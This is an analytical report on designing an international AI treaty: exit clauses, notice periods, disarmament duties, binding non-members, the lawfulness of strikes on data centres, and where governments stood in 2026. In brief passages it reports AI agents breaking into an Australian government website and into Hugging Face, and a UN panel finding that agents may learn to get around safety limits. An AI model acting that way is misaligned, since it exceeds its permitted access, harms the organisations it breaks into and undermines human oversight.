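The drafters expect that if the United States and China led the agreement, nearly every other country would join. They accept that neither government is worried enough today. The agreement's chip controls could pressure a reluctant third country, but the drafters offer no way to pressure the United States or China, whose cooperation the plan requires.

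### Finke's case for a fixed term and a quick exit

Finke makes more pessimistic assumptions about control. In Finke's scenario, NATO members and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI, some weaker but capable states stay out, and the parties cannot switch off one another's chips. Their main reason to comply is then to protect their reputations. A government that feels trapped might break the agreement, so Finke gives more weight than the other drafters to preserving a lawful exit.

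Finke surveys eight sets of treaty terms, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies a condition, such as success, that would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The table lists some of these cases and adds dates where the survey omits them.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
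|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, after which the treaty ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | It expired in 2009 |
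| New START, its successor (2010) | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months, or longer if the leaver is at war | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state ever joined |

Past treaties don't show that any one exit-clause design works best. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union broke it for years while still a member. Russia stopped taking part in New START without using the treaty's exit clause.

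Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when the parties could safely raise the computing limit, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's conditions for raising the limit, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments followed a similar sequence to protect the ozone layer, adopting a general convention that supported research in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits from the first day and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

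The fixed term has a drawback, which Finke partly acknowledges. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the fifth year preparing to race ahead, and can lobby governments not to renew it. A government that wants the limits to end can also wait for the term to expire, without citing any extraordinary event. MIRI's agreement avoids this drawback by having no end date, although MIRI envisages lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved the main safety problems.

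Finke would let a state leave before the five years are up in extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows twelve months for construction, but one company has already built a smaller frontier facility in about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to leave at about the time the outsider could start training.

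The calculation assumes that the members can neither stop the outsider from getting chips nor see its plans. With good monitoring, they could give notice earlier, so a longer notice period would do less harm. Construction times may also fall, which would make even four months too long.

Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The naval treaty supports only part of this argument. It bound its parties for more than fourteen years before any could lawfully leave, which makes it a fair model for five years without an exit. But it did allow withdrawal, and Japan withdrew at the first opportunity.

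Leaving out the exit clause would also make a later emergency harder to handle. Finke thinks that an outsider's gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be one of the likelier grounds for leaving under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers changed circumstances. But Article 62 applies only if the parties did not foresee the change. If the negotiators omitted the clause because no such outsider existed, they had considered the possibility, and other members could use the negotiating record to prove it.

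### Notice periods and the speed of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software, and their length is the time a skilled person would need to do them. METR counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. If the trend continued, the length of task AI can complete would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over a notice period of *t* months.

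| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Condition for leaving | Growth in task length during the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Three to four months | None | 1.8- to 2.2-fold |
| Five-year agreement (2026) | Four months | Extraordinary events | 2.2-fold |
| Compute-cap draft (2023) | Six months | Extraordinary events, which the leaver must state | 3.2-fold |
| The book's draft and MIRI's version (2025) | Twelve months | Extraordinary events; the leaver must also give up or disable its large chip clusters | 10-fold |

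If the best models can complete 27-hour tasks when a state gives notice, then on this trend they would be able to complete tasks of about 58 hours after four months and 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after twelve. A government that gave a year's notice because of what AI could do at the time would leave when the best models could complete tasks about ten times as long.

However, these figures describe AI development without a treaty, and a pause would change them. Until a state's exit takes effect, both it and the remaining members must obey the limits. If the treaty stopped progress completely, the members' AI would not become more capable during the notice period.

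A cap on computing power alone would not achieve this, because developers would keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that estimate, the same amount of computation would be about 1.4 times as effective after four months and three times as effective after twelve. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on better methods, though MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could be hard to detect.

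The larger uncertainty is what outsiders do during the notice period. Suppose an outsider has caught up with the members, whose own progress has stopped, and its AI then follows METR's trend. After four months, the outsider's AI will handle tasks about twice as long as a member's AI can. After twelve months, the tasks will be ten times as long. A year's notice is reasonable only if the members can keep chips away from outsiders, as MIRI proposes. Finke assumes they can't, which largely explains why the recommended periods differ so much.

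A notice period also has to protect the remaining members from the state that is leaving. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, a state with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in twelve days. Once inspections of such a state end, the other members have almost no time to react, which is the best argument for making it give up its chips before it leaves.

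A long pause could make that danger worse. Members would keep making chips to run existing AI models, so a state that left after several years could have far more computing power than when the pause began. Its AI might then improve faster than METR's trend for a while. MIRI's optional cap on chip production would reduce this risk, though members would have fewer chips for ordinary uses.

### Whether the right to leave is still a right

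A supreme-interests clause normally lets a state do what the treaty forbids when it thinks its survival is at risk. The two 2025 drafts use the clause's wording but remove most of that freedom. If a rival outside the treaty seemed close to building superintelligence, a member that wanted to catch up would first have to surrender the chips it needed to do so. After leaving, it could not buy replacements from members and might be attacked if it kept trying to catch up.

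Leaving would still release a state from inspections, limits on harmless research and its duties to help the other members. But the duty would take away much more than the means to build superintelligence. MIRI sets the threshold for a large cluster at about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so the state would also lose chips that hospitals or scientists use to run existing models. Neither draft lets a departing state keep those chips under continued inspection.

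The consequences of leaving Ruritania's pesticide treaty were severe enough to discourage exit over a small disappointment but mild enough to allow it in a disaster. For a country that depends on AI, losing every large computing cluster by leaving an AI treaty may be worse than almost anything the treaty could do to it. The exit clause would then give it no protection, and a cautious government would have less reason to join.

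Scher and colleagues accept that the disarmament duty goes further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone whether or not its builder belonged to the agreement, so no state can gain a right to build it by leaving. Giving up the chips also protects the departing state, because the others then have less reason to attack it. MIRI's *Summary* presents orderly withdrawal as one of several ways to avoid military conflict. A state that wants different terms would have to negotiate them separately.

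The reply is persuasive if superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. A state then has no interest in leaving to build it first, so the clause takes away nothing of value on that point. A government that believes it could control such a system will not accept this reasoning. The reply is also weaker for a state that leaves for another reason, such as abusive inspections or rules that Washington and Beijing changed without its consent. That state could promise never to build superintelligence, accept permanent monitoring of its chips and still have to give them up.

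The drafts may also fail to secure the disarmament they demand. They require a departing state to cooperate, but don't say that refusing would void its withdrawal. On a natural reading, a state that kept its chips for twelve months would breach the agreement but still leave it, and inspectors would lose their right to enter. A state could also comply by giving up its large clusters, then connect thousands of small ones after leaving, unless the agency had insisted on removing the small ones too.

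The drafters could close this gap by delaying the exit until the agency certifies that the state has disarmed, much as the Geneva Conventions delay withdrawal during a war. But under MIRI's version, where the United States and China can each veto the agency's decisions, either could then keep a third country in the agreement indefinitely by refusing to accept that it had disarmed.

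## Whether an AI oversight body could bind states that refuse or leave

Delaying a state's exit until it has disarmed works only if the state joined the treaty. An AI oversight body, meaning an international institution with power to set, verify or enforce limits on dangerous AI, would also have to deal with states that had left or never joined. Its authority over members would rest on their consent, but it would need a different basis for authority over these other states.

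### Former members and states that never joined

Former members are easier to bind than states that never joined, because states can agree when they join a treaty to duties that outlast their exit, as they do under the Energy Charter Treaty. An AI treaty could require a departing state to admit inspectors to its large data centres for ten years after it leaves. Scher and colleagues' draft instead provides that a state that has left "remains subject to Protective Actions", their term for measures up to military strikes. This puts a former member in much the same position as a country that never joined.

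The treaty would not bind a country that never joined. Yet under the draft, members would presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Suppose a non-member's national university trains a translation model with 3 × 10^24 computing operations, about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The country would have broken no promise, but members would presume that it was building something that could kill everyone. They would need some law outside the treaty to justify acting on that presumption.

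### An order from the Security Council

The UN Security Council has the clearest power to bind a state that refuses. It could find that uncontrolled AI development threatens peace, then order every UN member to ban training above a threshold, much as it ordered them in Resolution 1540 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The order would bind states that had left an AI treaty or never joined it.

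The United States and China could each veto a Security Council order on AI. When the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told it to concentrate on sharing good practice, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. No order can pass while that is American policy. If the policy changed, the two governments could use the Council to bind all other states and still veto any enforcement against themselves.

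Scher and colleagues cite UN Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test, as a precedent for protective actions against a former treaty member. The resolution is a good precedent for sanctions by the Council, but it did not authorise force and does not support treaty members acting without the Council.

### A duty of care for AI

The no-harm rule already binds every state. Most of its cases concern pollution, but Albania's duty to warn ships about mines was not environmental, so the idea behind the rule could extend to AI. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September 2026 that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia could ask whether the United States, where OpenAI is based, had taken reasonable care to prevent this. No international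 court has decided such a claim.

What counts as reasonable care depends partly on what other governments require. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that national rules are converging. South Korean and Chinese rules both single out systems trained with roughly 10^26 operations. The European Union sets extra requirements for the most capable models, and New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident. As such rules spread, a government that requires neither tests nor reports will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

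These measures are still far from establishing customary international law, because governments adopted them as domestic policy and not as duties under international law. Some are also voluntary. For example, an American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, and rejects mandatory licensing.

In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the American law professors Martin and Kelly rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should act against a danger of enormous harm even if its probability is uncertain. They cite the International Court of Justice's climate opinion and conclude that states must start building an international structure to govern artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). But the Court applied the principle to environmental harm, where it could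 draw on decades of treaties and practice. Their argument supports negotiating a treaty more than it shows that states already have a duty.

Even a well-established duty of care would not provide inspectors or set a numerical limit. A state could also object to the duty while it was forming. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. His statement is strong evidence that the United States objects to an oversight body, but much weaker evidence that it objects to a duty of care, since he did not claim that a state may let its AI systems harm other countries.

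### Chips and markets

Treaty members can impose economic costs on a state that refuses to join, even if they have no authority over it. They can decline to sell it chips, rent it computing power or buy its AI products. The political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard, and that members refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries. World Trade Organization rules restrict import and export bans, so members would probably have to rely on the exception for essential security.

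American chip controls on China show what this kind of pressure can do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that the United States was also restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. But he said China was ordering few H200s because it was building its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, the controls still work, but each year they continue gives China more reason to become self-sufficient, and once it does, members will have much less to withhold.

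Bessent defended the chip controls as part of keeping an American lead, so a country outside the treaty would reasonably suspect the same motive if an oversight body took them over. Members could ease that suspicion with an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, selling chips to any outsider that accepted inspections and kept to the limits.

### Force and self-defence

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states. The main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". A state can also consent to foreign forces on its territory.

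Scher and colleagues base their protective actions on Article 51. Their draft lets any member act alone on "credible evidence" that a state, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be proportionate, may not aim to take territory or change the regime, and must stop once the danger has gone. The member must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

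These limits would make an attack less destructive, but they wouldn't make it self-defence. The usual standard for acting before an attack comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Many governments accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn it.

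A strike on a data centre would be even harder to justify than one on a reactor. Israel feared that Iraq would build a bomb and use it deliberately. A government that trains an advanced AI may have no hostile plan, and the fear is that it will lose control of the system. An accident is not an armed attack, however many people it might kill. The attacking state couldn't rely on a plea of necessity either, because necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression.

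The drafters can reply that Article 51 rests on the assumption that the victim survives the first attack. If superintelligence would kill everyone, a state that had to wait for the attack could never use its right of self-defence. This is a serious argument for changing the law or for action by the Security Council, which can respond to any threat to peace. But it is a poor reason to let each government decide alone whether to strike, because the same reasoning would have excused strikes on every new nuclear programme since 1945.

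Scher and colleagues also list cases in which states acted against weapons programmes, including the cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges that the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force against such programmes, but not that doing so was lawful. The Security Council did not expressly authorise any of these actions.

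Among members, the draft has a somewhat better foundation, because they would agree beforehand not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. States outside the treaty would not have agreed to any of its terms. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, but only if the members' assembly decides to. Under the AI draft, one overconfident government could start a war, and the executive council would review the decision only afterwards. The United States and China could each veto a council finding that their own attack was unjustified.

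The threat of protective actions would also deter mainly weak states, because few governments would bomb a data centre in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it tried to create a system of nuclear control that no state could escape. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs once the controls worked. Baruch added that violators must face swift punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them.

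Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

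The dispute over the veto was only part of the reason. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Soviet leaders also expected the authority to have a pro-American majority, as the UN did at the time. American leaders would not disarm on the basis of a promise alone. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought the clause on punishment was a mistake. He believed that only a war could punish a great power, whatever the voting rules, so the clause would mostly alarm the Soviet Union.

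Scher and colleagues avoid that quarrel by giving the United States and China a veto each, but this means their council cannot punish either country. Timing is still a problem, because a halt would affect the country that is ahead differently from the one that is behind. The group concedes that its agreement would give up the American lead. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says China, for its part, cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The situation is still less lopsided than in 1946, because both rivals already have the technology and each has reason to fear an accident in the other's laboratories.

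### A narrow binding core

Governments that will not accept a powerful body may accept one with a small remit, as Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva proposed in July 2026. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) divides AI governance into three layers. A binding core would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. In the second layer, governments and developers would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, formats for incident reports and technical documentation. Each state would keep control of everything else, including content, data, industrial policy and most rules on deployment.

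Stauffacher's model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments kept their own banking laws but agreed on extra requirements for the few banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system. They identify these banks by size and by judgments about, for example, how closely each is tied to others. Stauffacher would likewise combine a compute threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations with evidence that a system's abilities go well beyond what existed before. The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals.

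This threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Their draft bans training runs above that limit, whereas Stauffacher's threshold only determines which systems fall under the core. Stauffacher's proposal leaves open what a state must do about such a system, which could be anything from testing it to stopping it. Negotiators can therefore agree on the outline fairly easily, but agreeing on those obligations would still be hard.

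Stauffacher argues that no country loses much by promising to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. That is true of the outcomes themselves, but the rules would restrict activities that might lead to them, and many of those activities would have turned out to be safe and profitable. The comparison with banking also makes AI oversight look easier than it would be, because the post-crisis banking standards are not legally binding and regulators can see a bank's accounts.

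### Which AI rules a state could refuse

The case for denying an opt-out was strongest where conduct exposes outsiders to grave harm they cannot protect themselves from. Applying this test to particular AI rules divides them much as Stauffacher does, with some differences.

| Rule | Could outsiders protect themselves? | Should states be free to refuse? | What each state would still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
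| Limits and checks on training above a compute threshold | Not if the system escapes control | No | Who may train, and for which permitted purposes |
| Securing the weights of dangerous models | Not after someone has copied them | No | Which security methods to use |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not before they know | No | How to handle lesser faults |
| Content rules | Mostly, through their own laws | Yes | What to allow, label or ban |
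| Labour policy | Mostly, through taxes, training and benefits | Yes | All of it |
| Military use | Hardly | Not for the gravest uses | Most weapons and operations |

**Training** is the easiest to place in the core, because a system that copies itself abroad or helps someone make a new virus would threaten people in every country. Setting the computing threshold is harder. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. A fixed threshold would miss more dangerous systems over time, while lowering it would bring in more universities and small companies.

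**Model weights** are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once they are stolen or published, nobody can recall the copies. A duty to protect weights is hard to reconcile with Stauffacher's wish to make open models, whose weights anyone may download, a global public good. The Swiss model Apertus is far below the threshold and so poses no problem, but a future Chinese open model might exceed it. Open models can also be useful for defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. The duty should therefore depend on tests for dangerous abilities as well as on size.

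**Incident reporting** belongs in the core more clearly than Stauffacher's scheme suggests. He makes common reporting formats voluntary, which is reasonable. But reporting itself is much like reporting an outbreak, since other governments cannot defend against a stolen model or an escaped agent they don't know about. The GCSP article suggests a 72-hour limit and a list of reportable events, including theft of weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control. South Africa's experience with Omicron suggests adding some protection for countries that report honestly.

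**Content rules and labour policy** can affect people in other countries a good deal. For example, a company in one country may use an AI system to replace call-centre workers in another. But governments can respond with their own laws, and an oversight body has no special ability to settle their disagreements about free speech and welfare.

**Military use** is the area where the test conflicts most with what states will accept. Outsiders can hardly protect themselves from an AI that launches a war by mistake, but states resist limits on their militaries, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence altogether. An exemption that wide would defeat a limit on training, because a government could move its largest training runs to the defence ministry. A workable core would therefore have to cover military training runs above the threshold while exempting most weapons.

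### Objections to a binding core

Critics fear that a small remit will grow, as the WHO's did when it expanded from quarantine to access to medicines. There is already some sign of this in AI. Stauffacher and the GCSP article both draw on a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, but Stauffacher's list of extreme risks includes military harm, while the GCSP article's instead includes large-scale persuasion and manipulation, which could give an oversight body a say over political speech. A treaty can guard against this with a closed list of risks that only an amendment ratified by each state can extend. It cannot fix the compute threshold in the same way, because the threshold has to fall as methods improve.

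The evidence about loss of control is also disputed. In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel reported that the Hugging Face break-in showed how agents might come to understand safety limits and get around them, but it did not predict that people would ultimately lose control. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that one panel member, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said that stirring up fear was not helpful and that scientists should work out what can be known. Chatham House adds that companies control most of the testing and have commercial reasons to withhold the results. This favours starting with duties to test and report, which would produce the missing evidence and require much less confidence than a ban on further progress, because they make sense whether the danger is large or small.

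One fair complaint about Scher and colleagues' draft is that the two leading powers, the United States and China, would dominate. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, in any member state, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the lower figure in about a week, so a Kenyan university could need permission from both governments for a modest project. The drafters answer that the arrangement reflects where power lies and that the council can admit more members. The draft could still keep the two governments' vetoes over raising the limits and leave routine approvals to neutral staff.

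For many countries the more pressing question is whether they will have advanced AI at all. Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives, and predicts that most states will reject binding rules that look like an attempt by the leaders in AI to keep others out. He proposes a bargain like the one in the NPT, which promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Many developing countries think that promise was never properly kept, so he wants funded access to AI from the start, through shared regional computing centres and help in adapting open models. This would also give the oversight body something valuable to withhold from states that left.

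Scher and colleagues' draft would give the head of the technical body an emergency power to lower a threshold or widen the ban on research immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. That limit is sensible, but the draft doesn't prevent the same official from issuing a similar order on the thirty-first day. A rule against repeated orders would help, as would publishing the reasons promptly.

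Finally, a regime without exits may attract no members, just as Ruritania would not join a pesticide treaty that it could never leave. Negotiators could let states leave some obligations but not others. A government that resented the body's budget or research programmes could opt out of those but would still have to report incidents and accept inspections of its largest data centres. Negotiators would have to write this division into the text or use two treaties. Even then, a government that distrusted the inspectors might stay out entirely.

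### Where governments stood in late 2026

Most of the countries that want an oversight body are not building the most advanced AI. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for mandatory testing and asking UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Twenty-two political leaders backed the statement, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

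Some states that did not sign still supported international action on AI. At the Security Council two days later, the French foreign minister called for an international framework, and his British counterpart said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation in general terms. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

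The United States opposes a global regulator but has been willing to deal with China directly. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

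When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. An unwritten understanding like this needs no exit clause, since either side can stop observing it.

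If a durable system of AI governance emerges, Chatham House expects it to do so only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. The Security Council adopted its open-ended rules on terrorist financing after such a crisis in 2001. Governments that want AI rules with better-designed exits would do well to negotiate them before a crisis.
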